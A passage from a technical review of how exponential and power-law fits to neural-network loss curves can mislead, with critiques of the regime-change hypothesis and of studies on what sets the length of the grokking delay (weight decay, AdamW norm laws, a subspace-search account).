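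The sum of three exponentials falls from 2.513 towards zero, and the sum of two never differs from it by more than 0.007. If x counts thousands of training steps, the three true time constants are 1,000, 333 and 200 steps, while the two-term curve has time constants of 633 and 225. An analyst with data accurate to two decimals could therefore report one fast process and one slow one, with time constants that match none of the three real processes.

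The curves eventually separate. At x = 3, f is 1.8 times as large as g because its slowest term outlasts the others. But both values are below 0.005 by then, so a little noise or a small error in the estimated floor hides the difference.

More precise data help only a little. *Lanczos3* gives the same values to five digits. Even when the analyst knows that the correct formula has three exponentials, the best fit puts the size of the slowest term at 0.087, with a standard deviation of 0.017, or about 20%. The true value is 0.0951.

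Two exponentials can also imitate two others. Bi, Fishbein and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilization of parameter estimates from multiexponential decay through extension into higher dimensions*, plot this pair:

- 0.2·exp(−t/20) + 0.8·exp(−t/150)
- 0.28·exp(−t/40) + 0.7·exp(−t/163)

The fast time constant is twice as long in the second curve, yet the curves never differ by more than 0.02. The researchers work on magnetic resonance, where one experiment can record two kinds of decay in the same sample. Components that are hard to separate by one kind of decay may differ strongly in the other. Measuring both gave more stable estimates of the time constants than measuring only one, even when the total measuring time was the same. A rough equivalent for training is to fit several curves from one run together. In the linear student, for example, the training and test losses contain the same time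 constants in different proportions.

The difficulty comes from the shape of the exponential itself. On a logarithmic time axis, every exponential decay has the same gentle slope, shifted left or right according to its time constant. Adding many of them blurs the time constants together. To see how much, suppose that a curve contains a wide range of time constants that bunch smoothly around values a factor q apart. If q = 10, the bunches might lie around 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Compared with a curve whose time constants are evenly spread on the logarithmic scale, the slope on that axis wobbles by a fraction

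√(πω / sinh(πω)), with ω = 2π / ln q

The wobble is about 6% for q = 10 but only 0.0005% for q = 2. Modes that bunch at every doubling of the time constant are therefore practically indistinguishable from a continuous spread. The review *Exponential analysis in physical phenomena* (1999) describes a theoretical limit on this kind of resolution, and the number of data points and recording length needed to reach it.

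*Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?* (Transtrum, Machta and Sethna, 2009) explains why such fits can still predict well. A smooth curve contains few independent pieces of information, because each value can nearly be worked out from its neighbours. A few combinations of the constants control almost the whole curve, and other combinations can change greatly with little effect. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) notes that in a sum of exponentials, one decay rate can fall if others rise to compensate. AutoLRS can therefore forecast the loss at the end of a block even though its fitted constants mean little individually.

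Fitting software can also miss the best fit. Transtrum and colleagues tested several algorithms on a sum of four exponentials for which a perfect fit existed, starting from deliberately unfavourable values. A standard version of the widely used Levenberg–Marquardt method succeeded in 33% of attempts, their improved version in 65%, and another common method, BFGS, in 8%. When an analyst compares smooth and staged formulas, the software may find the best change-point curve but miss the best sum of exponentials. The staged formula can then appear better only because the smooth one was fitted badly. It helps to start each fit from many different values and report every set of constants that fits within the noise.

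### One process with many rates

The examples so far have only a few time constants. A network may have thousands of modes, and their sum can look like a different kind of formula.

Suppose that each mode decays as exp(−kt), and that the rates k follow a gamma distribution, a common bell-like or steadily falling distribution over positive numbers. With shape a and scale b, the average over all modes is exactly

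L(t) = (1 + bt)^(−a)

This is a power law, although every mode in it decays exponentially at a constant rate. The fast modes disappear first, so the ones that remain are slower on average. The mean rate among what is left falls from ab at the start to ab/(1 + bt) at step t.

With a = 2 and b = 1/2,000, the initial mean rate corresponds to a time constant of 1,000 steps. A straight line through the logarithm of the loss at steps 0 and 2,000 gives τ = 1,440 steps. The same calculation at steps 10,000 and 20,000 gives τ = 8,250 steps. An analyst could mistake these for the time constants of two separate stages, the second almost six times as slow as the first.

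A single exponential would also seem to fit this curve. Over the first 20,000 steps, 0.024 + 0.87·exp(−t/1,530) accounts for 99% of the variation. But the true curve has no floor and no single time constant, and its value at step 20,000 is 0.008, about a third of the fitted floor. The fit would still narrowly pass Kam and colleagues' rule against high floors. The mismatch is visible in the pattern of errors, as the fitted curve starts too low, is then too high, then too low, and ends too high.

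Novikov derives the same formula for a network's modes and for groups of people who each learn exponentially at their own rate. Since power laws can also come from how often different situations occur, he concludes that one cannot infer a learner's internal structure from the shape of its learning curve. In principle the formulas differ at long times, but telling them apart requires measurements over a wide range of time and loss.

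*Power-law decay in first-order relaxation processes*, by Fondado, Mira and Rivas, describes a useful plot that doesn't depend on the time constant. It shows the slope of a decaying quantity on a logarithmic time axis against the quantity's remaining value. For a single exponential, the slope is steepest when 37% of the starting distance remains. For the power law above, it is steepest at 44%, and for a = 1 it is steepest at 50%. The analyst still has to estimate the floor and the slope from noisy data. The position of the steepest point also doesn't distinguish a single exponential from a stretched exponential, exp(−(t/τ)^β), which is steepest at 37% too.

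Fondado and colleagues also checked whether the fitted constants stayed the same when they changed the time window. In measurements of a material losing its electric charge, the constants of the power law stayed fairly stable, but those of the stretched exponential drifted. Comparing constants across windows is a better test than a high R² in one window, because a correct formula should give the same constants wherever the data are good enough to determine them.

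### A constant that drifts within one process

The linear student from the earlier section shows how far the fitted constant can drift. It uses the same fixed features and the same update rule throughout, and its equations are known. With r = 0.9 and η = 0.01, its training loss after the first few hundred steps is very nearly proportional to

exp(−t/τ)·t^(−3/2), with τ = 1/(4η(1 − √r)²) ≈ 9,490 steps

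The exponential comes from the slowest mode. The extra factor comes from the modes slightly faster than it, which take a long time to disappear. The local time constant, the loss divided by its current rate of fall, is therefore

1 / (1/τ + 3/(2t))

| Step | Training loss | Local constant, training loss | Local constant, test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 620 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 0.000013 | 3,900 | 4,700 |
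| 100,000 | 0.00000000003 | 8,300 | 8,400 |

The local time constant of the training loss grows more than sixfold between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then doubles, although the network does not change stage. At step 1,000, the test loss has a time constant about twice that of the training loss. Different time constants in the same run, even at the same step, are therefore not evidence of two processes.

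In theory the constant settles at 9,490 steps, but too slowly for anyone to observe. At step 100,000 it is still 12% short of that value, and the training loss is about thirty trillionths of where it started. Noise or rounding would stop the loss from falling long before then.

Plotting the local constant against the step helps distinguish drift from a change at a definite step. Under drift, while t is much smaller than τ, the local constant is about two thirds of the number of steps so far, so it keeps growing wherever the analyst places the windows. If the change happened at a definite step, windows entirely before it would agree with one another, as would windows entirely after it. The plot is therefore more informative than a comparison of one early fit with one late fit. But two level stretches in the plot only establish a change of speed, which may have an ordinary cause such as a lower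 learning rate.

### How much an exact curve could reveal

Loss curves can still contain information about the network, and *Spectral Indistinguishability and Learning-Curve Identifiability in Quadratic Networks* (Yang, 2026) proves that in one special case they contain almost all of it.

The network in that proof squares several weighted sums of its inputs and adds the results. It is trained to match a teacher network of the same form, using normally distributed inputs and infinitely small training steps. The teacher has a strength for each of several independent directions. If no strength can be written as a sum of rational multiples of the others, the exact loss over any stretch of time, however short, determines the network's starting state, except for sign changes that never affect the loss. Under one further condition, the same loss curve also determines the teacher's strengths and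 how many there are.

The proof works because the loss late in training is a sum of infinitely many exponentials. Each decay rate is four times a sum of teacher strengths, in which a strength can appear more than once. The condition on the strengths ensures that no two different sums are equal, so each exponential can be traced to particular parts of the starting state, and their values can be calculated from its size. This can fail when two teacher strengths are equal, and Yang gives an example in which two different starting states have identical loss curves.

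Yang then tried to recover the starting state numerically from the loss at six time points. The example had three directions, a known teacher and six unknown values. Some changes to the unknown values affected the losses 22 million times as much as other changes of the same size. The fit started only 2% away from the correct answer.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Error in the recovered values |
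|---|---|
| 0 | less than one part in 100 billion |
| 0.0000000001 | 0.09% |
| 0.00000001 | 8.5% |
| 0.000001 | 55% |

Each row comes from one attempt with the same pattern of noise, so the percentages are examples, not averages. Still, noise of about two millionths of the starting loss was enough to leave the fit much further from the truth than it started. Batch-to-batch noise in ordinary training is far larger. When the teacher was also unknown, the problem was about 20 times worse conditioned.

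A different measurement can avoid part of this difficulty. In a related problem, Yang considers two sets of training data built so that the networks' loss curves differ only slightly. The hidden difference has strength ε and lies in a pattern with r links. Telling the two sets apart from noisy loss measurements takes a number of measurements proportional to ε^(−2r). If the experimenter changes the starting weights and measures one component of the gradient, the number is proportional to ε^(−2). With ε = 0.1 and r = 3, that is a hundred measurements instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. The result applies only to choosing between two known alternatives, but it shows that an intervention can provide information that a longer record of the loss would not.

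Yang's analyst also knows the correct equations, which analysts of real networks rarely do. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens without that knowledge when the data follow an S-curve, the shape of a mode that grows from near zero. Early data determine the growth rate but contain little information about the final level or the turning point. The paper constructs S-curves with final levels of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 that grow in exactly the same way until each reaches half its final level, so even perfect measurements before that point could not tell them apart.

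In a simulated epidemic, S-curves fitted to the early cases repeatedly placed the turning point close to the date of the forecast. Similarly, if test accuracy has just started to rise during training, a fitted S-curve may wrongly place the middle of the transition near the current step.

### Averages over runs

Averaging several runs reduces noise, but the average curve can have a shape that none of the individual runs has.

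Suppose each network jumps from 0% to 100% test accuracy in a single step. At every step, a network that has not yet jumped has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. The share of networks that have not jumped after t steps is about exp(−t/10,000), so the average error over many runs is an almost perfect exponential with a time constant of 10,000 steps, even though each run is abrupt. The time constant describes how the jump times vary between runs and does not measure how fast any network learns the task.

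Averaging can also create false stages. If half the networks jump near step 1,000 and the other half near step 50,000, the average accuracy stays at 50% for most of the time in between. Of Manir and Rupa's five two-layer networks, three grokked at similar times, one grokked much later, and one never did. Their average accuracy would rise to roughly 60% over about 12,000 steps, stay there for almost 180,000, and end near 80%. This would look like the curve of a single network that learned in two stages but never fully learned the task.

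Psychologists have studied similar plateaus since at least 1899, when, as Novikov recounts, William Bryan and Noble Harter found one in the learning curves of telegraph operators. The explanation was that during the plateau the operators were reorganising their skill, moving from letters to words and then to phrases. This resembles the idea that a network makes hidden progress before it groks. But an average over different learners could also show a plateau. Only individual curves can distinguish these explanations, and even a single learner's curve may be an average over skills.

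When runs have similar shapes but different delays, an experimenter can align them at their own grokking steps before averaging, which preserves the steepness of the rise. Aligning them also introduces a small bias, because a noisy curve tends to cross a threshold when noise pushes it upwards, and this creates a slight jump at the point of alignment. It is safest to show the individual runs as well.

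The loss of a single run is also an average, over all its examples, so it can hide real stages in the same way.

### Case study: the regime change hypothesis

*Regime Change Hypothesis* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) proposes two stages of training, and its claim combines several of these problems. It studies networks with ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass the input on unchanged when it is positive. The activation pattern for an example is the list of units that receive positive input. While the pattern stays fixed, a network built only from such units computes a linear function of its input, plus a constant. The hypothesis is that the patterns settle first and that later training mainly adjusts the weights within them.

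That would be a change of kind, from choosing which units respond to tuning what they compute. The headline result is that changes in the activation pattern "decay 3 times earlier" than changes in the weights. It comes from the following calculation:

1. After each training batch, record the average absolute change in the weights.
2. On a fixed set of validation examples, record the share of units that have switched on or off since the previous batch.
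3. Smooth both curves, using a window of 30% of an epoch.
4. Rescale each curve so that almost all of its values lie between 0 and 1.
5. Divide the average height of the weight curve by the average height of the activation curve.

The average height is the area under the rescaled curve divided by the length of the run. Pérez-Corral and colleagues call these areas "relative cumulative-change proxies rather than direct stabilization times". A ratio of 3 therefore doesn't mean that the patterns settled in a third of the time.

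If both curves decay exponentially to zero and the run is long enough, each area is proportional to its curve's time constant, so the ratio of the areas equals the ratio of the time constants. Shorter runs can give a different ratio. If the time constants are 1,000 and 10,000 steps, a run of 100,000 steps gives a ratio of 10, but a run of 3,000 steps gives 1.7, because the slower curve is still falling when the run ends and the rescaling stretches its partial decline to cover the whole range. The experiments used early stopping, and the reported runs lasted from 4 to 159 epochs.

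In 13 of the 18 runs, the weight curve cannot have been a simple exponential. After rescaling, an exponential decay lies on or below the straight line from 1 to 0, so its area is at most 0.5, and the area of these curves was larger. In the run with the language model GPT-2, the weight curve's area was 0.97, so the weight changes stayed near the top of their range almost throughout. The activation curve's area was 0.08, which gives a ratio of 12, the highest in the study. But the weight updates barely settled in that run, so the ratio can't show whether the activations settled earlier than the weights.

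Rescaling also hides how large each change was. Once rescaled, a curve that falls from 1 to 0.9 looks the same as one that falls from 1 to 0.01. A low area for the activation patterns could mean that units had almost stopped switching, or that they switched more often at first and then continued at a steady lower rate.

The average of the 18 ratios is 3.85, but they range from 0.71 to 12, and half are below 3. Without the four largest, all from transformers, the average is 2.1. The one ratio below 1 came from a small network trained on handwritten digits. Pérez-Corral and colleagues attribute it to large fluctuations in the network's activation patterns during the first batches.

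The optimiser may have inflated the larger ratios. If every gradient shrank to a hundredth of its earlier size, the weight changes under plain SGD would shrink a hundredfold too. Adam divides by the recent size of each gradient, so its weight changes would soon return to about their earlier size, and the experiments used no learning-rate schedule to shrink them. Under Adam or AdamW, the weight curve can therefore stay high even when the gradients have become small, which raises the ratio for a reason unrelated to activation patterns.

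Grouping the published results gives some support to this explanation, but not much:

| Networks | Runs | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Other than transformers, with SGD | 6 | 1.8 |
| Other than transformers, with Adam or AdamW | 5 | 2.1 |
| Transformers, all with AdamW | 7 | 6.8 |

Across all networks, the average ratio is 4.9 with Adam or AdamW and 1.8 with SGD. Most of that gap comes from the transformers, and none of the reported transformer runs used SGD, so the results can't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the architecture. A direct test would be to train the same transformer with both optimisers, and again with a learning rate that falls to zero. If the ratio dropped sharply, much of it would reflect the size of Adam's steps.

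Pérez-Corral and colleagues also prove that, for almost any weights and input, a small enough change in the weights leaves the activation pattern unchanged. The result is correct, but it applies to a network with random starting weights as well as to a trained one, so it can't show that training enters a new stage. They acknowledge that the hypothesis itself remains unproven.

The study does support a more modest claim about when different parts of a network change. In 17 of 18 combinations of network and dataset, changes in the activation pattern were more concentrated early in the run than changes in the weights, on the rescaled measure. One smooth process with fast and slow modes could also produce this result, and the calculation does not identify a step at which one kind of learning ends and another begins.

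### A checklist for fitted stages

| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The data can't separate the exponentials | Very different sets of constants fit almost equally well, or the answer depends on the starting values of the fit |
| One process contains many rates | Errors keep the same sign over long stretches, and a power law fits as well or better |
| The constant drifts | Later windows always give larger constants, with no level stretches on either side of a definite step |
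| The assumed formula is wrong | A good fit to the early data predicts the rest badly, or the fitted floor lies above losses the network actually reaches |
| Averaging has changed the shape | The average has a plateau or a gradual slope that the individual runs lack |
| Rescaling has produced the difference | The ratio changes with the length of the run, or shrinks when both curves keep their original units |
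| The optimiser sets the speed | The supposed stages move or disappear under another optimiser or learning-rate schedule |

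## What sets the length of the delay

A fitted time constant is more informative when a theory gives its value before anyone looks at the curve. Grokking has one such constant, because the training rule determines how fast weight decay shrinks the weights. Several researchers have used this rate to derive laws for the length of the delay. A newer account describes the delay as a search for a particular internal representation. Supporters of both accounts have also changed networks partway through training, which tests what causes the delay far better than fitting a curve does.

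### How fast weight decay shrinks the norm

Let V be the squared weight norm. In gradient descent with weight decay, each step replaces the weights w by (1 − ηλ)w − ηg, where g is the gradient of the training loss. The squared norm becomes

(1 − ηλ)²V − 2η(1 − ηλ)(w·g) + η²|g|²

Once the network has fitted its training data, g is close to zero and the first term dominates. Since (1 − ηλ)² is very nearly 1 − 2ηλ, V shrinks exponentially at a rate of 2ηλ. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, its time constant is 500 steps, half that of the norm.

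Suppose that the network generalises when V has fallen from its value at the memorisation step, V_mem, to some threshold V\*. The delay is then

ln(V_mem/V\*) / (2ηλ)

With the same settings, a fall to a fifth of V_mem takes about 800 steps.

This argument can't be the whole story. If every weight shrank freely, the outputs would shrink too, and the network would stop fitting its training data. Small gradients have to push back in the directions that matter for the fit. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, worked out what happens when they do. They study training in the limit of infinitely small steps:

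dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

Here F is the training loss and t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Their theorem describes the path of the weights as λ approaches zero:

- Over any fixed stretch of time, the path approaches the one that training would take without weight decay. That path settles on a set M of weights that minimise the training loss.
- At times of order 1/λ, the weights drift along M in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. In rescaled time s = λt, the drift follows dw/ds = −P(w)w, where P(w) keeps only the part of w that points along M.

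The slow drift takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) training steps, or 1,000 in the example. The theorem also implies that V falls by at most a fraction 2ηλ per step, because P(w)w can't be longer than w, so the shortest possible time constant in the example is 500 steps. V stops falling when no part of w points along M, usually while V is still above zero.

Boursier and colleagues illustrate the two phases by filling in a 20 × 20 table of numbers from half of its entries. The true table combines only three independent patterns. With λ = 0.001, the training loss fell to nearly zero by about time 1, but the solution used more patterns than needed. The extra patterns started to fade around time 100, and by time 10,000 the solution matched the true table.

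They point out that the theorem by itself doesn't imply anything about test loss. Smaller weights help in this example because the norm of the weights is tied to the number of patterns. The theorem also assumes that the weights would converge without weight decay, which excludes classification tasks that the network can fit perfectly, because the weights can then keep growing forever. Most grokking experiments on modular arithmetic are of this kind, so the theorem doesn't cover them, though it supports the general picture.

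### A delay with proven bounds

*To Grok Grokking* proves the missing step, that the test error stays high and later falls, for ridge regression. The model has m adjustable weights on fixed features and learns from n examples, with m larger than n. In the simplest case, the correct answer is zero for every input. The examples give information about at most n directions in the space of weights. Along those directions, each step multiplies the weights by at most 1 − ημ/n − ηλ, where μ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ and Φ is the table of training features. Along the other directions, the gradient of the training error is zero, so the weights shrink more slowly, by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step. The weights along these other directions don't affect the training error, but their random starting values cause errors on new inputs.

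For a general target, let t₁ be the last step at which the training error is at least ε, and t₂ the first at which the test error is at most c. With high probability,

t₁ ≤ n·ln(6b²|w₀|²/ε) / (2ημ) and t₂ ≥ ln(K) / (4ηλ)

Here b is the length of the longest feature vector and w₀ is the list of starting weights. K depends on c, the scale of the starting weights and the number of surplus weights, but not on λ. The proof requires enough examples, even more features, and a small enough λ. Under those conditions, the test error eventually falls below ε.

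Weight decay appears only in the second bound, so lowering λ delays generalisation without delaying the fit. The main experiments used η = 1, λ = 0.0001, 1,000 weights and 100 examples. With these values and an error threshold of 0.01, a sharper version of the bounds for normally distributed features puts the fit before about step 1,500 and generalisation after about step 12,000. Halving λ doubles the bound on generalisation. The measured steps closely followed the predicted dependence on λ. This is the most secure derivation of a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), but it applies to a model with fixed features.

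### A law for AdamW

Most grokking experiments use AdamW, for which the derivation of the rate 2ηλ fails because AdamW's gradient-based steps can stay large when the gradients are small. In a network with 220,000 weights and η = 0.001, such a step can have a length of up to about 0.47 across all the weights. If the weight norm is 109 and λ = 1, the weight-decay step has a length of only 0.11.

Truong and colleagues therefore measured the rate in place of deriving it. They call their formula a first-passage law, because it predicts when a shrinking quantity first reaches a threshold:

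delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V\*) / (2κηλ)

The correction factor κ is the measured rate divided by 2ηλ. Its median was 0.24 over 39 runs of a one-layer transformer, so the norm appeared to shrink at about a quarter of the rate expected under plain gradient descent.

They took κ = 0.252 and V\* = 2,501 from runs with η = 0.001, λ = 1 and modulus 97, where V_mem was about 11,800. With these values the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 steps, and the networks grokked at around step 3,000. With κ = 1, it would give fewer than 800 steps. They then predicted the delay in 26 other runs of the same transformer on the same task, with different learning rates and weight decay. The mean error was 17.7%, across delays that ranged over a factor of 41. Grokking times varied by about 20% between seeds with identical settings, so the predictions could hardly have been more accurate.

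The error rose to 18.0% when they added MLPs, and to 23.3% when they also added other moduli. For modulus 53, it was 69.5%. The threshold was much lower for that modulus, at 1,203, but that explains only part of the error. Even with the correct threshold, the formula gives about 3,600 steps, while the median grokking step was 8,100.

### Auditing the law

None of the 26 runs helped to set κ or V\*, so the predictions are a real test, though mostly of the factor 1/(ηλ). At the original settings, the grokking step was about 3/(ηλ). The same formula, which doesn't include the norm, predicts the median grokking steps for the nine other combinations of learning rate and weight decay with an average error of 23%. This error isn't strictly comparable with that of the 26 predictions, because medians are easier to predict than single runs. Still, the norm ratio seems to contribute little. In a separate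 regression by Truong and colleagues, the learning rate alone had an R² of 0.98, and the logarithm of the norm ratio had an R² of 0.08.

Selecting fits by their R² also makes the law look more accurate than it is, since only 39 of the 57 passed. Ending each fit at the grokking step adds another bias. If V always reaches about the same threshold at that step, a run with a short delay must have a steep average slope. The researchers describe a correlation of −0.81 between κ and the grokking step in a two-layer transformer as physically expected, but ending the fits there would produce much of it anyway.

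The window caused more problems in that network, where the law failed or held depending on where the window ended. All 29 runs passed 95% test accuracy between steps 2,040 and 4,240. In nine of them, the norm then fell too far and grew back, and accuracy did not pass 99% until as late as step 46,880. The median R² of these nine fits was 0.14 when the window ended at 99% accuracy, but all 29 fits were good when it ended at 95%.

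Leaving out the floor distorts the estimate of κ the most. AdamW's steps keep adding to the norm while weight decay reduces it, so V levels off at a floor above zero. When Truong and colleagues included a floor in the fit, the estimated rates rose sharply. The table converts these rates to time constants of V for η = 0.001 and λ = 1.

| Network | κ without a floor | κ with a floor | Time constant without a floor | Time constant with a floor |
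|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1,670 steps | 910 steps |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.37 | 0.67 | 1,350 steps | 750 steps |
| MLP | 0.20 | 0.86 | 2,500 steps | 580 steps |

Adding a floor to the fit changes the MLP's decay rate from the slowest to the fastest. Much of the apparent fourfold slowdown under AdamW is therefore the error that omitting a floor always causes. In the two-layer transformer, adding a floor also reduced the variation in the rate between seeds from 15% to 6%.

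Even the better rate has to be measured, because nobody has derived it from AdamW's settings. A second two-layer design, with layer normalisation, had a κ of 0.175 without a floor, about half that of the first. Predicting the delay in a new kind of network therefore requires first observing grokking in that kind of network. The claim that the constants carry over from transformers to MLPs is also weaker than it looks, because four of the ten calibration runs used MLPs.

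### Freezing the norm, and holding it elsewhere

Experiments that change the norm directly provide better evidence that it matters. After networks had memorised their training data, Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm constant in three runs, and switched off weight decay in three others. None of these six networks had grokked by step 30,000, while all three networks without an intervention grokked between about steps 2,000 and 4,000.

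Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) soon revised their interpretation of this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They first recorded the norm at which MLPs grokked when it was free to change during training. With λ = 3, this norm stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 over a tenfold range of learning rates, although the grokking time changed sevenfold. They then held the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of this natural value throughout training. The networks grokked at whatever norm they were held at. Between ρ = 0.85 and 1.15, the grokking time was proportional to exp(7.5ρ), so raising ρ by 0.1 roughly doubled it.

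Holding the norm high therefore delays grokking but doesn't prevent it, and a run of 30,000 steps is too short to show which has happened. The norm also doesn't have to fall to its natural value before the network can grok. If a network makes progress at every norm, but much faster at lower ones, most of its progress will come late in the decline, within a narrow range of norms. The norm at the grokking step would then be stable even without a threshold.

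The exponential rule has limits. It flattens above about ρ = 1.25, and Truong and colleagues left the smallest modulus out of the fit. In an attention network without layer normalisation, the exponent was 15 instead of 7.5, so a 10% higher norm multiplied the time by about 4.5. Layer normalisation changed the effect because it largely cancels the scale of the weights feeding into it. On a parity task, holding the norm above its natural value did not fully reproduce the delay.

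A larger norm also makes each step smaller relative to the weights, which might slow learning, but this effect looks too weak to explain the result. A 10% larger norm makes the relative step about 9% smaller. If the time is inversely proportional to the relative step, it would grow by only about 10%, far less than the observed doubling.

One intervention counts against a simple threshold. Truong and colleagues multiplied all weights by 0.9 at the memorisation step, which cut V by 19%. Their law implies that grokking should have come about 420 steps sooner. The median change was a delay of 80 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from 353 steps sooner to 419 later. The predicted change falls just outside this interval, which comes from only three pairs of runs, but the later experiments support the result. In those experiments, a single rescaling changed the grokking time by no more than about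 15%, because training soon brought the norm back to its usual course.

Shrinking every weight by the same factor leaves the direction of the weight vector unchanged, and direction matters. In the May 2026 experiments, networks that grokked had turned by about 47° from their memorising solution when test accuracy reached 50%, while the six frozen networks had turned by only about 12°. The direction also changed about four times as slowly as the norm, with time constants of 4,794 and 1,182 steps, which suggests that the change in direction is the rate-limiting process. Truong and colleagues nevertheless give that role to the shrinking of the norm in their discussion of the rescaling experiment.

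They also offer a theorem that a network must turn by some minimum angle before it can generalise. The proof approximates the network by a linear model around the memorising solution. It takes the change in output scores needed to correct enough test answers, about 800, and subtracts twice the error of the approximation. Their worst-case estimate of that error is 1,450, so the result is negative and the theorem guarantees no minimum angle at these values. The 47° angle is observed repeatedly across runs, but it doesn't show which direction the weights turn in.

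### Computing the destination in advance

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, explain what sets the length of the delay for one family of tasks. In their main task, the network receives two of the 120 possible permutations of five objects and must predict the result of combining them. They trained an MLP with one hidden layer on 40% of the 14,400 pairs. Over 20 runs, the median memorisation step was 390 and the median grokking step was 64,050, with grokking steps ranging from 27,600 to 160,500.

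The network first turns each permutation into a list of numbers, its embedding. Each position in the list has a value for each of the 120 permutations, so it forms a pattern over them. In modular addition, the useful patterns are waves around the circle of numbers. The sine and cosine of one frequency span a two-dimensional subspace. A network whose embeddings use only that subspace can still tell all the numbers apart if the frequency shares no factor with the modulus.

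Permutations have a counterpart to frequencies, called irreducible representations or irreps. An irrep assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation, and it can't be broken into smaller assignments of this kind. The simplest useful example, the sign irrep, assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. For an irrep with d × d matrices, the following formula picks out its patterns:

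P = (d/120)·Σ χ(g)·L(g)

The sum runs over all 120 permutations g. χ(g) is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix for g, and L(g) is the reshuffling of the 120 permutations produced by combining each with g. P can be computed before training because everything in the formula comes from the table of correct answers. Each irrep contributes d² dimensions. The seven irreps of this task have d = 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, whose squares add up to 120.

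Jeong and colleagues prove that only combinations of complete irreps respect the symmetry of the task. The combination must also distinguish all permutations from one another, which the sign irrep doesn't. The smallest subspaces that meet both requirements have 16 dimensions. There are two of them, one for each irrep with d = 4, and Jeong and colleagues call each a target subspace.

Restricting the embeddings and output weights to a target subspace at every step reduced the median grokking step from 64,050 to 150. The restricted networks generalised before they finished fitting their training data at step 220. Without weight decay, restricted networks grokked at step 200 in all five runs, while unrestricted ones did not grok within 100,000 steps. A network that has the right representation therefore does not need a shrinking weight norm to grok.

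The controls rule out the possibility that any small subspace would help by making the training data harder to memorise. With a random 16-dimensional subspace, networks reached only 14% training accuracy. With half of the target subspace, they reached 36% in training and 23% on the test pairs. Networks using the 16 strongest directions of a network that had already grokked did better, but they needed about 3,000 steps and levelled off near 97%.

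The opposite experiment removes the target subspace. The sign irrep alone gives a network only the parity (even or odd) of each input, which determines the parity of the answer. That leaves 60 equally likely answers, so the network's accuracy over all pairs can't exceed 1/60. Each of the ten runs got exactly 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right, or 1.7%. This confirms that the network needs the missing information but, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't show that the usual delay is a search.

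### A prediction from the starting point

If the delay is time spent searching for the target subspace, a network that starts closer to that subspace should finish sooner. Alignment is the share of the embeddings' squared size that lies in the target subspace. A random start has an alignment of about 16/120, or 0.133. The researchers rotated the starting embeddings to 13 higher alignments, without changing their norms, and trained five networks at each.

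Before running the experiment, they chose five possible formulas for the grokking step and committed to the best-fitting one. They expected a power law with a floor:

grokking step = t₀ + C·a^(−p)

Here a is the starting alignment. They fitted each formula to the rotated runs alone and used it to predict the median grokking step of ordinary training, which was 64,050.

| Formula | Predicted step | Error |
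|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 63,158 | 1.4% |
| Power law without a floor | 45,194 | 29% |
| Exponential | 21,230 | 67% |
| Logarithmic | 11,721 | 82% |
| Hyperbolic | 3,347 | 95% |

Fixing the candidate formulas in advance prevents researchers from picking one after seeing the data. The winning formula has one more parameter than the others, but it still led by 30 AIC points when the exponential, the logarithmic formula and a modified hyperbola also had a floor.

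The 1.4% error makes the prediction look more precise than it is. The lowest rotated alignment was 0.14, so the formula only had to be extrapolated to 0.133. The observed median is also uncertain, since it was 76,650, about 20% higher, for the first ten of the 20 ordinary runs. The exponent p varied from 3.2 to 4.2 between fits and data splits. The experiment therefore supports a steep dependence on the starting point more firmly than it supports the specific curve. In a matching set of runs, rotating towards random 16-dimensional subspaces had no consistent effect.

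Jeong and colleagues derive the power law by assuming that alignment grows faster the larger it already is. They don't derive this growth from the optimiser, and they warn that real alignment can fall as well as rise. Their formula predicts when the network groks but doesn't describe how it gets there.

### Changing direction in the middle of a run

The initial position might matter only because it lets a network avoid memorising. To test this, the researchers paused 20 ordinary runs at step 5,000, long after memorisation, and rotated the embeddings towards the target, to an alignment of 0.7. The rotated runs grokked a median of 2.4 times sooner than the same runs left alone. Rotating by the same angle towards a random subspace gave a factor of 1.1, and the runs rotated towards the target grokked sooner in all 20 comparisons. For rotations at step 30,000, the factors were about 1.35 and 1.07.

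This is good evidence that alignment helps to cause generalisation, but also evidence that other factors affect the delay. According to the fitted formula, a network that starts training with an alignment of 0.7 groks after about 800 steps. A network moved to the same alignment at step 5,000 still needed roughly 20,000 more steps. Its other weights had already adapted to the memorising solution, and apparently the network had to undo that as well. The search account therefore has to include escape from the memorised solution, which the experiment was meant to rule out as the sole explanation.

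Random noise doesn't seem to drive the escape. Adding noise to the gradients and increasing its power a hundredfold changed the median grokking step only from 50,100 to 45,700.

Ordinary runs move towards the target during the delay, but they can generalise fully without reaching it. Median alignment was 0.545 when they grokked and 0.905 at the end of training, and eight of the 20 runs generalised fully despite ending with alignments between 0.33 and 0.57. For much of the delay, the sign irrep accounted for almost all of the part of the output that followed the task's structure (96% at step 10,000). A network in that state has learned a true regularity of the task, but that regularity alone can't produce the right answer more than once in 60 tries.

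### The delay as a race between two speeds

The delay depends on how quickly the network memorises as well as on how quickly it generalises. Jeong and colleagues repeated the experiment with small batches and with another optimiser:

| Training method | Memorisation step | Grokking step | Grokking step in the target subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, all data at each step | 390 | 64,050 | 150 |
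| AdamW, small batches | 15,200 | 19,300 | 260 |
| SGD with momentum, small batches | 21,600 | 23,200 | 1,070 |

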